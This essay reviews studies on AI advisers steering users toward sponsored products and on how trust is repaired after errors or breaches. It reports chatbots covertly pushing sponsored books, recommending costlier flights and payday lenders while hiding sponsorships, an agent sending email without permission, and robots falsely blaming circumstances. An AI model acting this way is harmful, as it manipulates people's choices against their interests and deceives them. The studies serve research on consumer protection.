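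Rules for banks would not cover every chatbot that people ask about money. Salkunrakentaja's *Tutkimus* (2026) reports that a review for the UK's financial regulator found that general-purpose chatbots operate largely outside the regulator's authorisation rules. In a survey cited there, a quarter of British consumers said they would trust such chatbots for financial advice, often without realising that they would not have the same right to complain as they would with a regulated adviser.

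Banks could also keep a human involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which giving a banker the final say over AI advice did not make the advice worse. Customers were also more likely to follow this joint advice than advice from the AI alone. That helps customers if the banker removes biased recommendations, but if she earns commission on the same fund, her involvement could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

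Customers can protect themselves by asking for a comparison before a recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* tested this on language models whose instructions included a hint to favour a sponsored, more expensive flight. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average share of sponsored recommendations across ten open models fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot was ordered never to deviate from its assigned fund, so the same request might not have changed its recommendation. But an investor who got both fees as a share of her contribution could still have seen which fund was cheaper.

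## A shopping assistant that steers buyers to sponsored books

A bank's chatbot can earn its owner money on a few financial products, while a general-purpose chatbot could do so on almost anything its users buy. In May 2025, Google extended advertising on desktop computers to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, the test's reported revenue reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks.

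OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads help pay for the Free and Go versions. Users who don't want ads can upgrade to a Plus or Pro plan, or stay on the free version and accept fewer messages a day.

If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements resemble those beside a newspaper article, where readers can see which part somebody paid for. But users can't easily check that the answers are independent, because they don't know what ChatGPT would have told them without advertisers. An experiment at Princeton University tested what happens when a chatbot promotes sponsored products in its answers, and whether buyers notice.

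### Five ways to promote a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans, all regular e-book readers, to choose a book to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 popular Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them five books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

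A random draw made one book in five "sponsored", and the researchers promoted these books in five ways:

- The search page listed them first.
- A chatbot listed them first but described every book neutrally.
- A chatbot had instructions to push buyers strongly towards them and never to mention the sponsorship.
- A chatbot pushed them just as strongly, but buyers read a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
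- A chatbot had instructions to push them without arousing suspicion, for example by keeping all its descriptions about the same length.

The sponsored books were drawn at random, so on average they suited buyers no better than the others. Buyers who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy among those who noticed |
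|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

Chatting instead of searching made little difference by itself, and the gap between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Persuasion had a large effect. If 20 of every 100 buyers would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot changed the choice of about 41 of the other 80. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. They were told that participants had agreed to be deceived, which may have made them more likely to comply. But the models in the labelled version were not told this, and they used much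 the same tactics.

Salvi and colleagues found that, with open persuasion, the chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of unsponsored books. They were also 96 percentage points more likely to contain superlatives or emotional language and 65 points more likely to connect the book to the buyer's tastes. Plainly false claims were rare. The chatbots also played down the unsponsored books, which were 55 points more likely to get caveats and 42 points more likely to get flat, minimal descriptions.

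Caveats and flat descriptions of the other books predicted a sponsored choice more strongly than any form of praise did. This is only a correlation, because the chatbots chose their tactics as each conversation went along. Praise was also so common that its effect would have been hard to detect. Still, unlike gushing praise, this kind of steering would be hard for a buyer to recognise, because she can't tell that a book deserved a better description unless she already knows it.

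Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, though buyers still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance. Per 100 buyers, open persuasion sells about 20 more sponsored books than concealed persuasion, but about 8 more people notice bias. If everyone who notices stops shopping there, concealment is more profitable when a lost customer is worth more to the company than about 2.7 sponsored sales. A shop that depends on regular customers could easily be in that position, so concern for its reputation might lead it to hide the steering better instead of giving it up.

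### How the researchers scored detection

After choosing a book, participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw a list of all the books recommended to them and marked the ones the system had seemed to favour. The accuracy score is the share of marked books that were sponsored. Everyone who had answered no scored zero.

The score therefore combines noticing bias with identifying the right books. With open persuasion, 22.3 per cent of buyers reported bias and their average accuracy was 80.1 per cent, for a score of 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9 per cent. Perfect accuracy would have raised the score to only 22.3 per cent, so most of the shortfall came from the 78 per cent who reported no bias.

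With search, by contrast, the few buyers who reported bias identified sponsored books little better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. About one buyer in ten seems to suspect a shopping site of bias whatever it does. With concealed persuasion, the share reporting bias was not significantly higher than with search, but those who reported it identified sponsored books correctly about two-thirds of the time, so some of them had noticed the persuasion.

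In the labelled version, 60 per cent of buyers said they had noticed no bias, although they were shown a warning and labels. They probably didn't all overlook both. Many may have thought that openly promoting a book isn't bias, or that a good bookseller is supposed to be enthusiastic. The score therefore measures how many people considered the recommendations biased, and it probably understates how many knew that the chatbot was promoting something.

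### What the label changed

The warning and label lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so the warning and label may have removed up to about a third of the chatbot's influence or none of it. The researchers ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, rather than randomly assigning people between the two. But they recruited both groups in the same way, and the two-week gap is unlikely to have changed the result much.

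Disclosing the bank's interest did not reduce its chatbot's influence either, but those investors did not know which fund earned the bank its bonus. The book buyers could see which products the chatbot was promoting, and their behaviour suggests that identifying the sponsored product isn't enough to reduce the chatbot's influence.

A well-informed buyer who saw the label would have ignored the chatbot's enthusiasm and compared the five books on their other details. Such buyers would have chosen sponsored books about 20 per cent of the time, but the actual rate was 55.5 per cent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people read the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to the way the chatbot was arguing. In some conversations, the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

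A more charitable explanation is that, before choosing, a buyer had read a long account of why the sponsored book suited her and perhaps one dull sentence about each of the other four. Much of that account may have been true. Discounting the praise would not have told her what was good about the alternatives, so the sponsored book could still have looked like the safest choice. To correct for the steering, she would have needed more information about the other books, which a label doesn't provide.

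### When buyers learned the truth

After choosing a book, buyers could keep it or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the experiment, including which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

| | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning the truth | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
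| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

The changes after all four kinds of chat were statistically significant, but the change after search was not. Most people had already taken the dollar, so a fall of 5 points is a sizable share of those who had kept their book. Of the 152 buyers who first kept their book after open persuasion, 26, or about one in six, switched to the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book.

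Even so, most of those who had kept their books stood by their choice. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would have been quick to take the money. Many buyers probably did like their book, because the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and the system picked titles that matched each request. Buyers who had used a persuasive chatbot were about as confident that their book was a good fit (an average of 3.79 on a five-point scale) as those who had used search (3.85).

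But the choice between a book and a dollar cannot show whether the chatbot led people to the wrong book. Suppose a reader values the sponsored novel at $3 and another novel, which the chatbot played down, at $5. She keeps the sponsored novel because it is worth more to her than $1, but the steering has cost her $2. The researchers could have measured that loss by letting people swap their book for another from the list. They can also learn little from the dollar offer about the roughly 62 per cent who had already preferred the dollar to the book the persuasive chatbot helped them choose.

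The researchers also suggest that trust built in conversation may be unusually fragile, because more people changed their minds on learning the truth after a chat than after a search. A simpler explanation is that fewer search users had a sponsored book to regret. If those who kept their books were as likely as other buyers to have chosen a sponsored one, then about 7 of every 100 search users had kept a sponsored book, compared with 23 of every 100 users of the persuasive chatbot. The net falls of 1.2 and 5.2 points then amount to about a sixth of the search users who had kept a sponsored book and just under a quarter of the chatbot users who had. With so few people changing their minds, that difference could easily be chance.

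Buyers in the labelled version had known all along which books were sponsored, but after the debriefing they changed their minds about as often as buyers who had not known. The debriefing also described the study as one about manipulation by AI, and this seems to have mattered more to the first group than the sponsorship.

### When the sponsored product costs more

The books were free to participants, and the sponsored ones were as good as the rest. A real sponsor may be paying to sell something that buyers would otherwise reject. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models would recommend such a product. The models played a travel site's booking assistant and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other. The site's instructions suggested favouring sponsoring airlines but did not require it. An assistant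 working for the customer should have recommended the cheaper flight.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored option 64 per cent of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49 per cent of the time to those who seemed poor.

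Wu and colleagues also had customers ask to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so 88 per cent of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But in an average of 65 per cent of the cases where models mentioned the sponsored flight, they didn't say it was sponsored. Claude Opus 4.5 left this out in nearly every case, although it was one of the models least inclined to recommend the more expensive sponsored flight. So customers can't judge how biased a chatbot is by how open it is about sponsors.

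No customers took part in this study, so it shows only what models recommend. The book experiment suggests that many people would follow such recommendations, but a fare twice as high is easier to spot than an unfair description of a novel.

### What a buyer can ask for

*Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026) tested four short requests, including one for a comparison table. The study repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and counted how often they still recommended the sponsored flight after each request.

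| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

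The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to choose by price, which did nearly as well on its own. The experiment did not test a request for a table without that instruction. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the customer stating exactly how to choose, which left the model little room to favour a sponsor.

That is easy with flights on similar schedules. The man who needs a vacuum cleaner could likewise ask for the cheapest machine under a certain weight with a certain battery life, if he knows what he needs. Someone who wants a good novel can't give a rule like that, but she could ask the chatbot to describe all five books at equal length and give two reasons against each. This would address the caveats and flat descriptions that seem to have influenced buyers most. Neither experiment tested such a request, and a chatbot might not follow it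 fully. The chatbot with concealed instructions was told to keep its descriptions to similar lengths, but its descriptions of sponsored books were still 29 words longer on average.

The replication also gave its models only a mild suggestion to favour sponsors, while the bookseller's instructions were forceful. Newer models may respond differently too. When Wu and colleagues changed the site's instructions to say that only the customer's interests mattered, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time. That instruction came from the site, not the customer, but it shows that telling a model to put the customer first can backfire. A customer is safer asking for prices and other facts she can check elsewhere.

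These requests take very little effort, so people can make them routinely without first noticing that something is wrong. This matters because 78 per cent of buyers noticed no bias even when the chatbot was openly pushing sponsored books. *Just Ask for a Table* recommends teaching the habit in schools and predicts that price-comparison services will limit how much sponsors can overcharge.

Neither remedy does much to help someone who needs money urgently. In both studies, a user in financial trouble asked for advice from a model instructed to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans. In the replication, the ten open models mentioned such a lender or loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested also recommended the lenders more than 60 per cent of the time, although they were instructed to do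 so only when it was necessary for the user's benefit. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which recommended them in at most 1 per cent of cases.

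## What restores trust after an error or a breach

Most people who chose sponsored books never noticed that the chatbot was steering them. When users do notice, or catch an adviser in a mistake, the company behind it can try to regain their trust by apologising, denying fault, explaining what happened or promising to do better. How well each response works depends partly on whether people blame a lack of ability or a lack of integrity.

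### Mistakes and deceptions

A mistake is weak evidence against an adviser's ability, because able advisers make some too. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure that her adviser is able. Able advisers get one case in ten wrong, and inept ones get four in ten wrong. After a single mistake, the chance that hers is able is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

Four right answers in a row would take her back above 80 per cent.

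She learns much more from a deliberate deception, because honest advisers don't deceive people on purpose. If she is certain it was deliberate, no number of honest answers afterwards should persuade her that the adviser is honest, but usually she can't be certain. Suppose an honest adviser says something that looks like a deception in one case out of 100, and an opportunist does so in one out of five. One such case should lower her confidence in the adviser's honesty from 80 to about 17 per cent, and she would need 15 clean cases to get back above 80. Even that assumes an opportunist would keep cheating at the same rate instead of behaving well until she trusted it again.

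Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, argue that people weigh evidence about skill and honesty differently. Most of us believe that a skilled person can have a bad day but an unskilled one can't perform brilliantly, so we give more weight to successes than to failures. With honesty we do the reverse, because we believe that a dishonest person may behave well when it suits them but an honest one would never steal. Since apologizing means admitting guilt and promising to improve, they predicted that an apology would work better than a denial after a lapse of skill, and worse after a dishonest act.

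In one study, 200 students imagined hiring a tax accountant and watched a filmed job interview. The recruiter said that contacts at the applicant's last firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax rules, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales.

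| Accusation | Her response | Rating of her integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Did not know the rules | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Broke the rules on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Broke the rules on purpose | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The results fit the prediction but, surprisingly, apologising after the accusation of ignorance made her seem more honest and hardly changed how competent she seemed (4.56, against 4.46 after a denial). Neither apologising nor denying fully undid the damage, judging by a pilot study in which other students rated their likelihood of hiring her at about 5 before they heard the accusation.

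In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by the state accounting board that found the job candidate guilty or innocent. When the board found that she had broken the rules on purpose, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had denied it (2.72) or apologised (2.63). But they said they were less likely to hire her after the false denial (2.82) than after the apology (4.07).

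A guilty person gains from a denial only if nobody proves the offence. Without a ruling, denying a deliberate offence raised the hiring rating by 0.88 points compared with apologising, but when guilt was proved, it lowered the rating by 1.25. On those figures, which come from separate groups of students, denial gives the higher expected rating if the chance of proof is below about 41 per cent. Customers can seldom prove that a chatbot steered them on purpose, so a dishonest operator has good reason to deny it.

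Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found in two experiments that silence was a poor response to accusations of either incompetence or dishonesty, because it neither disputes the guilt nor promises improvement. The advice to deny accusations of dishonesty is less certain. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which apology did more than denial to restore cooperation after an opportunistic act, at least in short interactions.

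### A chatbot that corrects itself

Chatbots often make factual errors, and the company that runs a chatbot can choose who corrects them. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. While discussing health, Drew made a false claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, one group read a correction on a web page, another heard it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third heard it from Drew. Participants then rated Drew on seven-point scales.

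| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

People gave up the false belief to a similar extent in all three groups, but they thought better of the chatbot, Drew, when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. But nobody rated Drew before the error and every group received a correction, so the data don't rule out that Drew lost some credibility in all three groups and lost less when it corrected itself.

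The study was also small. The published statistics imply that the analysis covered about 102 of the 120 people, and the advantage in trustworthiness could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. With groups of that size, the researchers could also have missed a difference of as much as a point in the effects on belief.

Drew made the same false claim about health in every group, but participants could see it as an honest mistake or a deception, depending on who corrected it. An adviser that finds its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't, and some participants reasoned this way when Drew corrected itself. One said, "It tells me that he learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." But the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so neither showed whether Drew could find a mistake by itself. In the expert group, another participant concluded that Drew had been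 "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

Sen and Lee also cite an experiment in which people judged agents that corrected their own errors to be more capable than agents that made none. If that holds generally, a chatbot could gain trust by making small mistakes and then admitting them.

Friendliness may have made Drew's correction more persuasive. Among people who heard the correction from Drew, those who had told it more about themselves changed their beliefs more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was close to zero in the other two groups. Sen and Lee advise designers to treat small talk as groundwork "for future repair and persuasion". The evidence is thin, because with about 33 people in the group, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. If Sen and Lee are right, small talk would be just as useful to a company trying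 to persuade customers of something false.

### Repeated failures

Repeated mistakes are a harder test of trust repair than a single well-handled one. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot co-worker that failed three times and responded with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of the four fully restored trust. In the University of Michigan's account of the study, Robert suggests there may be a limit beyond which trust cannot recover completely.

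The participants' loss of trust seems largely sensible. In the earlier example, three mistakes in a row should lower a user's confidence that her adviser is competent from 80 per cent to about 6 per cent, and an apology doesn't change the adviser's error rate. A promise to improve deserves some belief after one failure, but very little after it has been broken twice. Esterwood worries about robots that really have improved, because people who have given up on a robot never find out that it has got better.

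Webb, Huang and colleagues point out in *When Robots Say No* (2025) that people may have had no time to recover between the repeated failures. In their own experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused a call for help only once, for 30 seconds, halfway through the game. Half got the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building, which was true in both versions of the game. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10.

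| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| The true reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the immediate loss of trust, but people who had read it regained almost all their trust by the end. This recovery was warranted, because the robot had a good reason to refuse and helped reliably afterwards. On a longer questionnaire, the explanation made almost no difference. Trust started at about 70 and fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 points with it.

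The players couldn't see whether anyone needed rescuing, so a lie might have worked as well. Webb and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions and then gave one of several reasons. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. A robot that had disobeyed for its own reasons would therefore regain more trust by falsely blaming circumstances than by admitting what it did.

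### Biased shortlists from a person and a program

Langer, König and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, compared how people react when a person and a program commit the same breach. In the final sample, 121 people in Germany, nearly all psychology students, acted as hiring managers at an insurance company that wanted a diverse workforce. In each of 12 rounds, they received a shortlist of applicants from either a colleague or an automated system. In rounds five to eight, the shortlists were mostly men, although about half the applicants were women. Before round nine, participants read an apology saying the problem had been solved.

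Trust in the colleague fell further than trust in the system after the biased lists, and it recovered more after the apology. Langer and colleagues suggest that people see less intention to discriminate in a program. Participants had also trusted the system less to begin with, so their trust in it had less room to fall, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the colleague's trustworthiness rating ended up below the system's.

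What people did with the shortlists was much the same in both groups.

| | Rounds 1–4 | Biased lists, rounds 5–8 | After the apology, rounds 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the colleague's list | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Accepted the system's list | 69% | 28% | 69% |

Participants could check each shortlist against statistics on all the applicants, so they didn't have to rely on their general opinion of the adviser. They rejected most of the biased lists and went back to accepting most lists once these were balanced again. A customer who can't check advice this way has to rely on her general trust, and greater tolerance of a program could then cost her money. A biased program may well repeat its bias until somebody fixes it, so its lack of a bad motive is a poor reason to be lenient.

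Some participants had read at the start that their adviser usually did good work but could make errors. With the automated system, this warning seemed to make both the breach and the apology matter more. The finding is fragile, because it mostly disappeared when the researchers added the excluded participants back to the analysis, many of whom had misremembered whether they had read the warning.

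A later test also did not reproduce the difference between person and program. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) reports two experiments, with 170 and 154 participants, that again included a shortlist made up mostly of men. People reacted similarly to the shortlist whether a person, a program or both together provided the support. Tan and colleagues' players learned more slowly from losses to an AI, but nobody in that game apologised or offered an excuse. So there is no firm evidence that people in general forgive a program's breaches more readily than a person's.

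### Good work without permission

An AI agent that sends emails and changes files can do a job well and still do something its user didn't want. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
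|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check the files for an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, even though most thought the text was adequate or better. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without permission. A milder form appeared with the schedule, when eight students were surprised to find that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

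In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the students were satisfied with the agent's ability but doubted its integrity. An agent cannot settle such doubts by writing better emails. The students wanted control over its actions, and 15 of the 20 asked for better previews.

The students' caution about the email was reasonable even if the agent was reliable. Suppose one email in 20 contains something a student would pay $10 to take back. Each preview is then worth 50 cents to her, which is probably more than the value of the few seconds it takes. She needs a preview less when the agent recommends an internship, because she can still ignore the recommendation. The assignment mattered more than the email, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it.

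The study doesn't fully separate quality from permission, because the email also got the lowest rating for success. The agent also didn't break an explicit limit, since its task was to write and send the message. One student admitted telling it to send the email but still thought it should have paused first. People might react more strongly to an agent that ignored a clear prohibition, and they might not see a preview button as enough to fix the problem.

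### When an opportunist apologises

An apology should raise a user's trust only if a trustworthy adviser would be more likely to offer it than an untrustworthy one. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommended an expensive fund, and a customer thinks it equally likely that it did so for the commission or by honest mistake. If the chatbot would apologise in either case, its apology leaves the chance of an honest mistake at 50 per cent. If she trusts the chatbot more afterwards, her confidence has risen but her judgment is no more accurate. A chatbot can apologise to every customer at no expense to the bank, so she should expect a dishonest bank to have it do so.

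She learns little from a $20 refund, even though it costs the bank money, because a bank that expects to earn $200 from her in future gains by paying $20 to keep her, whether it is honest or not. She learns more from a remedy that would do a dishonest bank too much damage to offer, such as giving up the commission or letting outsiders inspect the chatbot's instructions. An honest bank loses little by doing either, because it wasn't making money by steering its customers.

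Self-correction can be informative for the same reason, depending on what the adviser corrects. Drew had nothing to gain from a false belief about spinach, so an opportunist in its place would have corrected the claim just as readily. If a chatbot admits, unprompted, that the fund it recommended yesterday costs more than another, it gives up a sale, which an opportunist would rarely do unless the sale was small.

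When an AI adviser makes a mistake through lack of ability, users can often test for themselves whether the problem has been fixed. Someone whose chatbot got a tax rule wrong can ask it several questions she knows the answers to, although she would learn little about its honesty this way.

Trust repair that works only on people's feelings could leave them trusting the wrong systems. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of people and robots. Trust was highest, at 73 on the model's scale, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where the teams completed only a third of their tasks. It was lowest, at 38, in the scenario where the teams got the most done. No real people took part, so the result shows only that a mismatch between trust and performance can arise under the model's assumptions.
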